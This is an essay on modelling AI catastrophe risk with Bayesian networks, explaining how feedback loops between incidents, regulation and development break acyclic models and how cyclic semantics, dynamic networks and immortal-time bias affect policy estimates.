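# Feedback Loops and Adaptive Governance in Probabilistic Models of AI Risk

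## The loops in AI risk and the networks that cannot hold them

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables connected by arrows, in which each variable has a table of probabilities given its direct causes. Analysts use these networks to estimate the chance of a bad outcome when they have few past cases, as with ship collisions, accidents that spread through chemical plants, or damage to ecosystems. Some researchers now propose using them for risks from artificial intelligence. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends them for judging when AI has made cyberattacks intolerably more dangerous, because one network can combine test results, incident reports and expert opinion. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a thesis on modelling AI risk, uses them for arguments about AI catastrophe in general.

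The arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a loop, but causes in AI risk often do. An alarming incident can prompt regulation, which can slow development, which changes the chance of another incident, and rival companies and states react to all of these. A modeller who wants to use a Bayesian network has to decide how to handle such loops, and that decision can change the model's results.

### Four variables and their tables

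A simple model of AI risk might have four binary variables. Development (D) is either fast or slow. A warning shot (W), regulation (R) and catastrophe (C) each either happen or don't. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that could change what people do about the risk. One arrow runs from development to warning shots, because hurried work probably causes more accidents, and another runs from warning shots to regulation. Arrows also run from development and from regulation to catastrophe.

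The variable at the tail of an arrow is a parent of the variable at its head. Each variable has a conditional probability table that lists its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Variable | Parents | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Fast development (D) | none | 0.5 |
| Warning shot (W) | D | 0.8 if development is fast, 0.1 if slow |
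| Regulation (R) | W | 0.9 after a warning shot, 0.1 without one |
| Catastrophe (C) | D and R | Fast: 0.20 without regulation, 0.10 with it. Slow: 0.02 without, 0.01 with |

To get the probability of any complete story, multiply one entry from each table. This rule is the factorisation of the network:

P(X1, ..., Xn) = ∏ P(Xi | parents of Xi)

For the four variables it becomes:

P(D, W, R, C) = P(D) × P(W | D) × P(R | W) × P(C | D, R)

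The chance that development is fast, a warning shot occurs, governments regulate and catastrophe still happens is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 3.6%. The eight combinations that end in catastrophe have a total probability of 7.2%. The tables need nine numbers, while a full list of probabilities for four yes-or-no variables would need fifteen, and the difference grows quickly as a model gets bigger.

The saving comes from the missing arrows. *A Causal Mapping Approach to Constructing Bayesian Networks* (Nadkarni and Shenoy, 2004) explains this with a used car whose mileage and brand affect its performance, which in turn affects whether someone buys it. The network has no arrow from mileage to purchase, which means assuming that once the buyer knows how well the car performs, its mileage makes no further difference. In the AI example, the missing arrow from development to regulation means assuming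 that governments respond to warning shots and not directly to the pace of development. That assumption may well be false, but critics can at least see it in the graph.

The multiplication is valid because the variables can be ordered so that every cause comes before its effects, here D, W, R, C. Probability theory always allows a modeller to work through such an order, giving each variable's probability conditional on all the variables before it. In the network, the modeller only needs to condition on the variable's parents. Nadkarni and Shenoy note that such an order always exists if the graph is acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself.

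### The arrow from regulation back to development

Much proposed AI regulation is meant to affect development, for example by requiring tests before release. So the graph needs one more arrow, from R to D. This arrow completes a cycle in which development affects warning shots, warning shots affect regulation, and regulation affects development.

No sequence works any more, because the table for development now requires a value for regulation, the table for regulation requires a value for warning shots, and the table for warning shots requires a value for development. The modeller can still multiply the four tables, but the results are not guaranteed to add up to one. A circular graph is no longer a Bayesian network in the ordinary sense, though it can have a mathematical meaning under further assumptions. *On the Foundations of Cycles in Bayesian Networks* (2023), for instance, treats cycles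 as feedback that stabilises.

John Norton gives a more practical reason for the ban on loops in Landscape Logic's *Incorporating dynamics and feedback into Bayesian modelling of natural resource systems* (2010), a report for an Australian environmental research programme. A network is useful because measuring one variable improves the estimates of related ones, but the standard mechanism for updating those estimates cannot deal with a loop. Norton calls this limitation serious, and one of his examples is adaptive environmental management, where managers change an action once they see its consequences. Adaptive governance of AI has the same kind of loop, because its rules and decisions change in response to what people observe about AI.

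Jackson and colleagues describe an "ongoing feedback loop" in which analysts feed fresh evaluation results into the network and revise its estimates. This loop updates the model from outside, but it does not represent feedback within the model, such as a government reading the same results and passing a law that changes what developers build. Their discussion of the method's limits covers scarce data, oversimplified variables and maintenance, but not the ban on cycles.

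Combining several experts' acyclic graphs may well produce a cycle too, according to *Beyond DAGs* (2019), which argues for a different kind of causal model. An engineer might draw arrows from development to incidents and from incidents to regulation, while a lawyer draws only an arrow from regulation to development. The combined graph runs from development through incidents and regulation back to development, which breaks the rule against cycles.

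### Four loops

A circle of causes can amplify or dampen a change. In a reinforcing loop, a rise in a variable leads to a further rise in that variable, while in a balancing loop it leads to a fall. A loop is balancing if it has an odd number of arrows along which more of the cause means less of the effect, and reinforcing if it has an even number or none.

Four loops matter most for AI risk:

- Incidents, regulation and development (balancing). Faster development causes more incidents, incidents bring regulation, and regulation slows development. The reaction may be late: Jackson and colleagues observe that when companies or governments control a risk that other people bear, public opinion takes time to force a change in safety standards.
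- Rivals and haste (reinforcing). When one developer speeds up, its competitors fear falling behind and speed up as well, which gives the first developer a new reason to hurry. This is racing: developers or states cutting safety effort or hurrying because rivals may get ahead.
- AI that speeds AI research (reinforcing). Better AI systems do more of the work of building AI, so their successors arrive sooner and do more still. Limited computing power or slow experiments could weaken the effect without changing its direction.
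- Capability, safety research and safer systems (balancing). More capable systems pose more danger, the danger draws people and money into safety research, and the research makes systems safer, so the danger falls again. Safer products may also sell better, though, and if the revenue pays for more capability then a reinforcing loop runs through some of the same variables.

These loops share variables, which makes it hard to guess their combined effect from the diagram. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* describes a technical standard that alters research incentives, which then shifts the course of capability development, competition between developers, and eventually the risk of catastrophe. A rule in the balancing loop of incidents and regulation can therefore also affect the reinforcing loop of rivals and haste. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how strong each effect is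 and how long each reaction takes, which the signs on the arrows don't show.

### Observing a variable and setting it

Most questions about governance are about the effects of an action, which are calculated differently in a network from the implications of an observation. The usual example is a garden sprinkler. Suppose it rains one day in five and the gardener runs the sprinkler only on dry days. A neighbour who sees the sprinkler running can conclude that it isn't raining. If the neighbour turns the sprinkler on himself, he learns nothing about the weather, and the chance of rain is still one in five.

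An intervention sets a variable from outside instead of observing its value, and is written as, for example, do(sprinkler = on). To calculate its effects, the modeller removes every arrow that points into the variable, fixes its value, and leaves the other variables' tables unchanged. In *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, the grass is wet with probability 0.99 if it rains and the sprinkler is on, and 0.90 if the sprinkler is on without rain. If it rains one day in five, turning the sprinkler on gives wet grass with probability 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.90, or about 92%. Observing that the sprinkler is on gives 90%, because this gardener never runs it in the rain.

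The same distinction changes the garden result by only two percentage points, which hardly matters, but it reverses the conclusion in the AI example. In the acyclic network, an analyst who learns only that governments have regulated would raise the probability of fast development from 50% to about 80%, because regulation mostly follows warning shots and warning shots mostly follow fast development. The chance of catastrophe is then 8.2%, against 6.3% in worlds without regulation, so regulation looks harmful.

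If governments regulate regardless of what has happened, the arrow from warning shots to regulation disappears and development stays at fifty-fifty. The tables are the same as before, but the chance of catastrophe is now 5.5% with regulation and 11% without it, so regulation halves the risk. Someone who compared regulated with unregulated worlds, without asking why governments had regulated, would have concluded that regulation raises the risk.

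The modeller left the arrow from regulation back to development out of these calculations. That arrow is the only route by which regulation could change the pace of development, so intervening on regulation in the acyclic network has no effect on that pace.

### What modellers do with the unwanted arrow

Some loops are mistakes that the modeller should correct. In Nadkarni and Shenoy's used-car example, a buyer infers a past accident from a dent. The accident caused the dent, but a modeller who carelessly transcribes the buyer's reasoning could draw arrows in both directions. Likewise, an AI expert who says that "the incidents show how fast the labs are moving" is citing the incidents as evidence of the labs' speed, not as its cause.

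If the loop is real, the simplest remedy is to delete an arrow. *Causal diagramming for assessing human system risk in spaceflight* (Antonsen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2024) describes a working rule of this kind at NASA, whose risk board draws acyclic diagrams of the dangers to astronauts' health. When the people drawing a diagram find a feedback loop, they must pick the variable that most likely comes first and put it earlier in the chain. The board wanted the diagrams mainly so that specialists from different fields could discuss a risk using a shared picture, and the rule seems sensible for that purpose. *A Bayesian network approach to making inferences in causal maps* (Nadkarni and Shenoy, 2001) similarly tells the interviewer to ask which of two mutual influences is dominant.

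Another option in the 2001 paper is to merge the variables in the circle into one. Development, warning shots and regulation could become a single variable called "state of the AI field", with one arrow to catastrophe. This removes the circle, but it also makes it impossible to examine the effect of regulation by itself.

Alternatively, the modeller can include the reaction's average effect in another table. In the example, this means removing warning shots and regulation and setting the probability of catastrophe to 12.6% if development is fast and 1.8% if it is slow. The overall risk is still 7.2%, so the forecast is unchanged. But if governments stop responding to warning shots and regulate with probability 0.1 whatever happens, the risk in the full network rises to about 10%. The smaller network still gives 7.2%, and the analyst cannot tell from it which number to change. More generally,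 Landscape Logic notes that a network without time can reproduce a system's behaviour only through single values, such as an average or a steady state.

More elaborate repairs keep the loop's effects but add variables. *CP-logic* (2009) gives an example in which angina causes pneumonia with probability 0.3 and pneumonia causes angina with probability 0.2. An acyclic network can match this behaviour if the modeller adds an artificial variable for each illness, representing whether it arises from a cause outside the loop, and makes both artificial variables parents of both illnesses. The other common repair is to give variables a separate copy for each period, so that regulation this year affects development next year. *Probabilistic ecological risk assessment for deep‐sea mining* says that splitting variables or adding time steps can partly overcome the problem.

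All of these are simplifications, and every model simplifies. So when is cutting a loop harmless?

One answer is that it depends on the model's purpose. Itani, Ohannessian and colleagues (2010), in *Structure Learning in Causal Cyclic Networks*, note that a model doesn't need cycles to represent accurately how often combinations of values occur. But if the causes are cyclic, an acyclic graph will get the causal structure wrong and may give false predictions of what happens when someone intervenes in the system. A forecaster who expects everyone to go on reacting as they do now may therefore lose little accuracy by cutting the loop, while an adviser comparing policies risks much larger errors.

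In the four-variable example, with the arrow from regulation to development deleted, imposing regulation leaves a 5.5% chance of catastrophe. If regulation lowered the probability of fast development from 50% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would be about 3.3%. If it instead pushed the work towards hurried rivals and raised that probability to 75%, the chance would be about 7.8%. All three figures are below the 11% baseline, but only because regulation also halves the risk directly in the example's tables. Without that direct benefit, the chance with hurried rivals would be 15.5%, so regulation would increase the risk.

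*A Structurally and Temporally Extended Bayesian Belief Network Model* (2013) describes loops as extremely difficult to represent in simple networks unless they have reached equilibrium. Its example is glucose, which raises insulin, which lowers glucose. For a body at rest, one typical value of each may be good enough. AI development has no obvious equilibrium, since capabilities are rising and the rules are still changing, so a table of average reactions could go out of date quickly.

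The period that the model covers may matter most. *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018) observes that apparent loops, such as the one between predators and prey, can disappear once time is taken into account, because the number of predators now affects the number of prey in the next period. In Nadkarni and Shenoy's 2004 paper, the time frame of the decision determines whether to keep both arrows or only one. If a law takes three years to affect developers, a six-month forecast can omit the arrow from the law back to developers with little loss of accuracy. A forecast for the next thirty years covers enough time for developers and the law to affect each other several times.

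## What goes wrong mathematically when a network has a cycle

A modeller who thinks a loop is too important to cut could keep all the arrows and fill in the tables as usual. An example with two variables shows what happens. Warning shots (W) and regulation (R) each either happen or not, with an arrow in each direction. The effect of regulation on warning shots includes development's part in the loop, so development is no longer a separate variable.

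Suppose an expert thinks governments regulate with probability 0.6 after a warning shot and 0.1 without one. The expert also gives a warning shot a probability of 0.1 under regulation and 0.4 without it. Again, the numbers are only illustrations. To apply the usual rule, multiply one entry from each table for every outcome:

| Outcome | Entry for R | Entry for W | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot and regulation | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
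| Warning shot, no regulation | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Regulation, no warning shot | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Neither | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

One of these four outcomes must happen, so their probabilities should add up to 1. They add up to 0.85.

In *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem*, Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini (2025) explain what the total of the products means. They treat each variable as a fixed function of its parents and a random disturbance. For given values of the disturbances, the functions may have no solution, one solution or several, where a solution is a set of values for the variables that satisfies every function at once. The total is the average number of solutions.

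In the example, the first table could mean that governments regulate whatever happens with probability 0.1, only after a warning shot with probability 0.5, and never with probability 0.4. A warning shot could happen whether or not there is regulation with probability 0.1, only without regulation with probability 0.3, and never with probability 0.6. Most combinations have exactly one consistent outcome. But with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, governments regulate exactly when there is a warning shot, and a warning shot happens exactly when there is no regulation. No outcome satisfies both conditions, which accounts for the missing 0.15.

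Dividing every product by 0.85 gives valid probabilities, but they no longer match the expert's. The chance of regulation after a warning shot, for instance, falls from 60% to about 27%, because rescaling discards the contradictory 15% of cases, the only ones where warning shots and regulation respond to each other. The modeller added the second arrow to represent those cases. Ferradini and colleagues give a general rule for cyclic models that amounts to this rescaling, and they prove that the ordinary product rule works only when the average number of solutions is 1.

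### One association, two answers

No probabilities can match both tables in this example, because their odds ratios differ. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. After a warning shot, the odds of regulation are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Without one, they are 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second, which is 13.5. The same calculation on the other table gives (0.1/0.9) ÷ (0.4/0.6), or 1/6.

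For any set of probabilities for the four outcomes, both calculations must give the same answer:

odds ratio = [P(both) × P(neither)] / [P(W only) × P(R only)]

The odds ratio is the same whether the analyst starts from warning shots or from regulation. A ratio above 1 means the two events tend to occur together, and a ratio below 1 means they tend to occur apart. The expert's tables would require the ratio to be both above 1 and below 1.

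In a static network, each variable appears once. If no table entry is 0 or 1, a two-variable loop in such a network is consistent only if its two tables have the same odds ratio. In a balancing loop, one arrow raises the probability of its effect and the other lowers it, so one odds ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1, and the loop is inconsistent whatever the numbers. A reinforcing loop can be consistent, but experts who estimate its two tables separately would almost never produce equal odds ratios.

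The two tables can disagree without the expert being confused. Tables counted from the same historical record would agree automatically, but the expert was describing responses: what governments do after a warning shot, and what happens to warning shots after governments act. Regulation follows warning shots in one table and precedes them in the other, but the network has only one variable for regulation at both points.

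*On the Foundations of Cycles in Bayesian Networks* has a similar example from medicine. One study measures how many patients with a fever have Covid-19, and another measures how many Covid-19 patients have a fever. Covid-19 causes fever, but fever might also weaken the immune system and make infection more likely. If the studies don't record whether the fever or the infection came first, a network that combines them has a cycle.

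That paper first asks which probability distributions, if any, satisfy every table in a cyclic network. It calls this approach constraint semantics, and two yes-or-no variables can produce three different results:

- **No distribution.** This happens if governments regulate exactly when there is a warning shot and warning shots happen exactly when there is no regulation.
- **Infinitely many.** If each variable simply copies the other, "both" and "neither" can have any probabilities that add up to 1.
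- **Exactly one.** Suppose each event has probability 3/4 without the other and 1/2 with it. Then "neither" has probability 1/10 and the other three outcomes have 3/10 each.

An acyclic network also implies that some variables are independent of others. According to the paper, most cyclic networks would probably have no solution if these independence conditions were added too.

### Running the loop until it settles

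The paper's other approach, limit semantics, always gives an answer. The modeller picks enough variables to break every cycle and delays the loop's effect on them until the next round. The tables then give the probabilities for one round, which become the starting point for the next, and this repeats indefinitely. The answer is the distribution that the rounds approach or, if they never settle, their long-run average.

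Suppose regulation responds to warning shots in the same round, but warning shots respond to regulation in the next. If there is a warning shot now, the chance of another in the next round is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 22%. If there isn't, the chance of one in the next round is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 37%. This is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Starting from a round without a warning shot, the probabilities for later rounds are 37%, 31.5%, 32.3% and 32.2%, after which they barely change. The long-run probability of regulation is 26.1%.

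The paper proves that the rounds settle on a single distribution from any starting point if no table entry is 0 or 1. Otherwise they may not. For example, if regulation and warning shots follow the contradictory rules above and both respond one round late, the loop goes through all four outcomes in turn and then repeats, so the outcomes have a long-run average but the rounds never settle.

The long-run probabilities of 32.2% and 26.1% are the same whichever arrow the modeller delays. How often the two events occur together is not:

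| Delayed arrow | Both in one round | Warning shot without regulation | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation to warning shots | 19.3% | 12.9% | Positive |
| Warning shots to regulation | 2.6% | 29.6% | Negative |
| Both arrows | 8.4% | 23.8% | None |

The first two rows describe the same history, in which warning shots and regulation take turns affecting each other. The association is positive if each warning shot is paired with the regulation that follows it, and negative if each regulation is paired with the warning shot that follows it. Both of the expert's tables hold throughout this sequence, but no single pairing satisfies both. In general, according to the paper, the variables that the modeller didn't pick keep their full tables, while those the modeller did pick are only guaranteed to have the right overall probability.

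The choice of which effect to delay changes the estimated chance of catastrophe, even when the expert's numbers stay the same. Suppose catastrophe has a 5% chance in any round with a warning shot but no regulation, and can't happen otherwise. The chance per round is then about 0.6% if the modeller delays the effect of regulation, and about 1.5% if the modeller delays the response of governments. The paper leaves this choice to people who know the subject, which seems right, but before the model can produce an estimate, someone has to decide how quickly governments and developers react.

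### Equations instead of tables

Economists often face such loops, since the price of a product affects supply and demand, which in turn affect the price. They commonly use a structural equation model, which replaces each variable's table with an equation that gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and a random disturbance. Pearl and Dechter (2013), in *Identifying Independencies in Causal Graphs with Feedback*, first published in 1996, explain that multiplying tables cannot give the joint distribution of a feedback system, but solving the equations together can.

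Suppose the number of incidents per year is 10 minus the strictness of regulation, and strictness is half the number of incidents. Both equations hold with about 6.7 incidents and a strictness of 3.3. This is also a balancing loop, but it has no contradiction because incidents and strictness, unlike yes-or-no variables, can take intermediate values. So part of the trouble with the two-variable network comes from treating regulation as something that either happens or doesn't.

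Spirtes (2013, originally published in 1995), in *Directed Cyclic Graphical Representations of Feedback Models*, says that econometricians commonly use equations with cyclic dependencies to describe feedback that has reached equilibrium. The underlying causes act forward in time and form no cycle, and the cyclic graph is a compact way of drawing an infinite acyclic one. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, likewise trace causal cycles to descriptions of equilibrium or approximations of a process over time.

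But a solution can exist without the process reaching it. If governments react four times as strongly, so that strictness is twice the number of incidents, the equations have a solution at about 3.3 incidents. But if there are 4 incidents at the start, each reaction overshoots that solution by more than the last. Governments set strictness at 8, which brings incidents down to 2. They then relax strictness to 4, and incidents rise to 6. When they tighten it to 12, the model predicts minus 2 incidents.

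Pearl and Dechter's main result concerned which variables a cyclic graph implies are independent. They assumed that the equations have exactly one solution for any values of the disturbances, and they treated this as equivalent to stability. *On Deducing Conditional Independence from d-Separation in Causal Graphs with Feedback* (Neal 2011, first published in 2000) shows that a single solution is not enough for the result to hold.

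Neal's counterexample has seven yes-or-no variables. Under some conditions, one variable must equal a second, while the second must be the opposite of the first, which is the same contradiction as in the warning-shot example. The equations as a whole still have a solution, but only because the variables further up the graph take values that avoid those conditions. The loop therefore restricts its own causes, and this links two variables that should be independent. Neal reports a suggestion from Pearl that the result can be restored by requiring that step-by-step updating can reach the solution from any starting point. Neal remarks that having to check this makes cyclic networks less attractive.

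Even in well-behaved linear models, a missing arrow means less than it does in an acyclic network. Spirtes discusses a graph in which two variables affect each other and each also has an outside cause. The two variables could be incidents and regulation, with the reliability of AI systems as the outside cause of incidents and the political mood as the outside cause of regulation. The graph has no arrow from reliability to regulation, but reliability is informative about regulation even if an analyst knows the political mood and the number of incidents. Many incidents despite reliable systems suggest that regulation was weak.

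Bongers and colleagues describe what is probably the most serious difficulty for policy analysis, which is that a cyclic model with exactly one solution may no longer have exactly one after an intervention. Suppose two AI developers copy each other's pace, except that a rule forces one of them to go slowly. The only solution is that both go slowly. If an analyst then asks what would happen without the rule, "both fast" and "both slow" fit equally well, and nothing in the equations determines which is likelier. The method Ferradini and colleagues propose would give each a probability of one half, but nothing known about the developers supports that number. Bongers and colleagues define a class of "simple" models, in which every subset of the equations has exactly one solution given the other variables. These models avoid the problem, but the model of the two developers isn't one of them.

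### Whether AI risk reaches an equilibrium

Some loops in AI may settle quickly enough for an equilibrium to be a fair approximation. In the warning-shot example, each round removes 85% of the remaining distance to the long-run probabilities, so about 2% is left after two rounds. If rival developers respond to each other within weeks, while the technology changes their incentives over years, treating their rivalry as if it were at equilibrium may cause little error.

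Legislation is slower. If each round takes three years, then after two rounds, or six years, more capable AI systems may have changed the chance of a warning shot without regulation, which the expert put at 0.4. That would change the long-run probabilities too.

Catastrophe is harder to include in the loop because it is irreversible, so the probability that it persists into the next period has to be 1. *On the Foundations of Cycles in Bayesian Networks* cites the view that zeros and ones are usually modelling mistakes, but this 1 follows from the meaning of "irreversible". It also makes the long-run probability useless for comparing policies, because catastrophe eventually happens with probability 1 under any policy that leaves at least some fixed positive risk in every period.

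Analysts need the hazard, which is the probability of catastrophe in one period given that none has happened yet. With a hazard of 1% a year, the chance of catastrophe within thirty years is about 26%, and a policy that halves the hazard lowers that chance to about 14%. The long-run limit is 100% in both cases, so the limit alone would not show the policy's benefit.

A modeller could instead leave catastrophe out of the loop and calculate the hazard from the long-run probabilities of warning shots and regulation. This is more sensible, but the choice of which arrow to delay can still more than double the result, as in the example above. The method also ignores the years before the loop settles, when governments may not yet have responded. Those years could be the most dangerous, and a catastrophe in the second year would end the process before it reached equilibrium. To include these early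 years, the modeller needs a separate copy of each variable for each period, as in a dynamic Bayesian network.

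## Unrolling the loop through time with dynamic Bayesian networks

Making a separate copy of each variable for each year removes the loop. Every arrow then points either to a later year or to a later variable within the same year, so no path can lead back to where it started.

A network of this kind is called a dynamic Bayesian network, and each period's copy of all the variables is called a time slice. The idea goes back to *A Model for Reasoning About Persistence and Causation* (Dean and Kanazawa, 1989), which combined knowledge about causes and effects with knowledge about how long facts tend to stay true. AI risk involves both, since laws have causes and tend to stay in force once passed.

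### Two small networks

A modeller doesn't have to draw fifty copies of everything to cover fifty years. Murphy (2002), in *Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, defines the whole model using two small networks. The starting network gives the probabilities for the first slice. The transition network gives each variable's probabilities in any later slice, where its parents can be in the same slice or the one before. The modeller "unrolls" the model by repeating the transition network as many times as necessary. The probability of a complete history is again a product, with one table entry for each variable in each slice:

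P(history) = ∏ P(Xi,1 | parents of Xi,1) × ∏ P(Xi,t | parents of Xi,t)

The first product covers the variables in slice 1, and the second covers the variables in slices 2 to T. With the four variables from the first example, each slice after the first contributes

P(Dt | Rt−1) × P(Wt | Dt) × P(Rt | Wt) × P(Ct | Dt, Rt)

This network differs from the static one only in that development now depends on the previous period's regulation. Because the graph has no cycles, the probabilities of all possible histories sum to 1. Murphy points out that "dynamic" refers to the changing system, not the graph, which has the same arrows and transition tables in every period.

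### Five periods of warnings and regulation

A smaller example makes the arithmetic easy to follow. At any time the world is unregulated, regulated or in catastrophe, and it starts unregulated. The numbers include the effect of development and are again illustrations, not estimates.

In an unregulated period, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If no catastrophe occurs, the chance of a warning shot is 30%, and after a warning shot there is a 50% chance that governments regulate starting in the next period. Under regulation, the chance of catastrophe is 2% per period. Regulation and catastrophe are both permanent.

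An unregulated world therefore moves to regulation with probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 13.5%, and stays unregulated with probability 76.5%. In the second period, the chance of catastrophe is 0.765 × 0.10 + 0.135 × 0.02, or about 7.9%, which brings the total so far to 17.9%. Repeating this step gives the following results:

| After period | Unregulated | Regulated | Catastrophe | Catastrophe if governments never respond |
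|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 13.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 58.5% | 23.6% | 17.9% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 44.8% | 31.0% | 24.2% | 27.1% |
| 4 | 34.2% | 36.4% | 29.3% | 34.4% |
| 5 | 26.2% | 40.3% | 33.5% | 41.0% |

The loop reduces the chance of catastrophe by 7.5 percentage points over five periods. It makes no difference in the first period and very little in the second, because governments need a warning shot before they act. Over twenty periods the difference is about 30 points, with a 57.9% chance of catastrophe if governments respond and 87.8% if they don't.

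### The same process in a static table

Suppose an analyst wants a static network of the same five periods, with one variable for regulation, one for catastrophe and an arrow between them. To fill in the table, the analyst runs the process many times and sorts the resulting worlds by whether governments ever adopted regulation. The worlds with regulation include those where governments adopted it in the fifth period, too late for it to take effect.

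| | Share of worlds | Catastrophe by period five |
|---|---|---|
| Governments adopted regulation | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| Governments never adopted regulation | 57.6% | 54.5% |

This table is partly right. The weighted average of its two rows is 33.5%, the same as in the dynamic network, so the analyst's overall forecast is correct. The rows are also correct as observations. Someone who learns only that governments regulated at some point should put the chance of catastrophe at 4.9%.

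A policymaker who used the static network to predict the effect of regulation would overestimate it. Regulation has no parents in that network, so intervening on it gives the same probabilities as observing it, and regulation appears to reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 50 percentage points. In the dynamic network, the chance of catastrophe over five periods is 9.6% if regulation is imposed from the start and 41.0% if it is forbidden, so the real difference is about 31 points.

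Neither row correctly predicts what a policy would do, and both errors make regulation look better than it is. A world that has a catastrophe before its government acts counts as unregulated, even if that government would have regulated later. Regulated worlds, by definition, had no catastrophe before regulation took effect, and they have fewer of the five periods left in which to have one.

The bias is large enough to make useless regulation look effective. If the chance of catastrophe stayed at 10% per period under regulation, the static table would still show catastrophe in 22.5% of the worlds that regulated and 54.5% of the others.

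The same illusion can make warning shots look protective. Even if nobody ever responds to them, catastrophe happens in about 25% of the worlds with at least one warning shot and 71% of those with none, because worlds that last longer have more time to experience a warning shot.

Adding warning shots to the static network doesn't fix the problem. Among worlds with at least one warning shot, the table would give a 4.9% chance of catastrophe with regulation and 30.3% without, which still doesn't match the effect of any policy. The row for regulation without a warning shot would have no cases.

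In the earlier four-variable example, comparing regulated with unregulated worlds made regulation look harmful, because governments mostly regulated when development was fast. Here the comparison exaggerates regulation's benefit. A real history of AI could contain both effects, and it isn't obvious which would be larger.

### Immortal time

Epidemiologists call the survival problem immortal time bias. "Immortal time" is a period of a study in which the people in one group could not have died, because of how the researchers defined the groups. According to *Immortal time bias in pharmaco-epidemiology* (2008), researchers first identified the bias in the 1970s, in studies of whether heart transplants prolong life. A patient has to live long enough to receive a heart, so anyone who dies on the waiting list ends up in the comparison group.

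Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025), in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, explain immortal time bias using Nobel Prize winners. A study could match each winner with a scientist who published similar work at the same time, and follow both from the date of publication. The winners would tend to live longer even if the prize had no effect on health, because they had to survive until the award and the other scientists didn't.

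Yang and colleagues draw this as an acyclic graph with a separate copy of each variable for each period. Death in the first period has an arrow to winning the prize in the second, because dead scientists don't win, and another to being dead later. Early death is therefore a common cause of the supposed treatment (winning) and the outcome (being dead later). In the AI example, catastrophe corresponds to death and regulation to the prize. A static graph has only one variable for catastrophe and already has an arrow to it from regulation, so adding an arrow from early catastrophe to later regulation would create a cycle.

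The bias can be large in real studies. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, describe an analysis of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer that applied several methods to the same question. With immortal time, the hazard ratio was 0.56, which makes the treatment look strongly protective. When the researchers copied the design of a randomised trial, the hazard ratio was 1.12 (uncertainty range 0.96 to 1.28), which matched the trial's results.

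An obvious repair is to ignore the periods before regulation and start the clock when regulation takes effect. But Yang and colleagues argue that excluding immortal time doesn't fully remove the bias, because early deaths still all go to the untreated group. The AI example agrees. This table shows the chance of catastrophe per period that an analyst would calculate over the five periods, depending on what happens to the time that regulated worlds spent waiting:

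| Treatment of the waiting time | Worlds or periods with regulation | Worlds or periods without regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as regulated | 1.0% | 15.0% |
| Leave it out | 2.0% | 15.0% |
| Count it as unregulated | 2.0% | 10.0% |

Only the last method gives the correct hazards of 2% and 10%. It corresponds to Yang and colleagues' person-time approach, which counts a scientist as a non-winner until the award and as a winner afterwards. They warn that this works only if the analyst also accounts for anything else that affects both the timing of treatment and survival. The example has no such factor, but in the real world the danger of the technology could be one. If more dangerous technology produces both more warning shots and more catastrophes, the regulated periods will mostly occur in the more dangerous worlds.

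Nobody can count outcomes across thousands of AI histories, so the numbers in AI risk models often have to come from experts. The wording of a question could easily introduce the same confusion. An expert asked for "the chance of catastrophe by 2040 if there is strong regulation" might picture regulation that starts tomorrow, or the futures in which regulation eventually arrives. In the example, the correct answer is 9.6% under the first reading and 4.9% under the second. For "no regulation", the answers are 41.0% and 54.5%. A dynamic network avoids the ambiguity because it requires the chance of catastrophe in a single period, given the regulation in force at the time.

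### More parents, longer memories

All this makes dynamic networks sound clearly better, but they need more information than static ones, and much of it is hard to get.

Adding periods doesn't add probabilities to estimate if the transition tables are the same in each period. The three-state example needs only four (10%, 30%, 50% and 2%), whether it covers five periods or fifty. The number grows when a variable has more parents. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents needs eight probabilities. If the previous period's value of each parent also matters, it needs 64, and if two rival companies' recent decisions matter too, it needs 256, which is more than an expert can answer thoughtfully about one variable.

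A modeller needs fewer probabilities if the influences of earlier periods are assumed to add up. Murphy describes models that replace one large table with a weighted average of small ones, each based on a single earlier period. For a yes-or-no variable that depends on its own last five values, this reduces 32 probabilities to ten, plus the weights. But a weighted average can't represent a government that acts only after two bad years in a row, because the effect of one bad year can't depend on whether the other was also bad.

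Waiting times cause a related difficulty. In the three-state example, an unregulated world has a 13.5% chance of moving to regulation in every period, however long its politicians have been working on a bill. Murphy notes that if a state has a fixed chance of continuing, the time spent in it always follows a geometric distribution, which is memoryless. Modellers can fix this by dividing the state into stages that the world has to pass through, or by adding a variable that counts down the time remaining. Either could represent a bill in committee or a law with an expiry date.

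Such stages can change the results. Suppose that governments adopt regulation after a warning shot as before, but it takes one more period to come into force, during which the chance of catastrophe stays at 10%. The chance of catastrophe by period five then rises from 33.5% to 36.4%, so the delay removes almost two-fifths of the loop's benefit.

### The length of a slice

The modeller also has to decide how much time each slice covers. If an effect can only arrive in the next slice, the length of a slice sets a minimum delay for every reaction. If a modeller treated all five periods as one slice, regulation would arrive only after the slice had ended, and the chance of catastrophe would be 41.0%, the same as if governments never responded.

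Milder versions of the mistake are harder to notice. Over six periods, the original example gives a 36.9% chance of catastrophe. With three slices, each twice as long, and all the probabilities converted accordingly, it gives 38.9%. The only change in the assumptions about governments is that they have to wait longer for the next slice.

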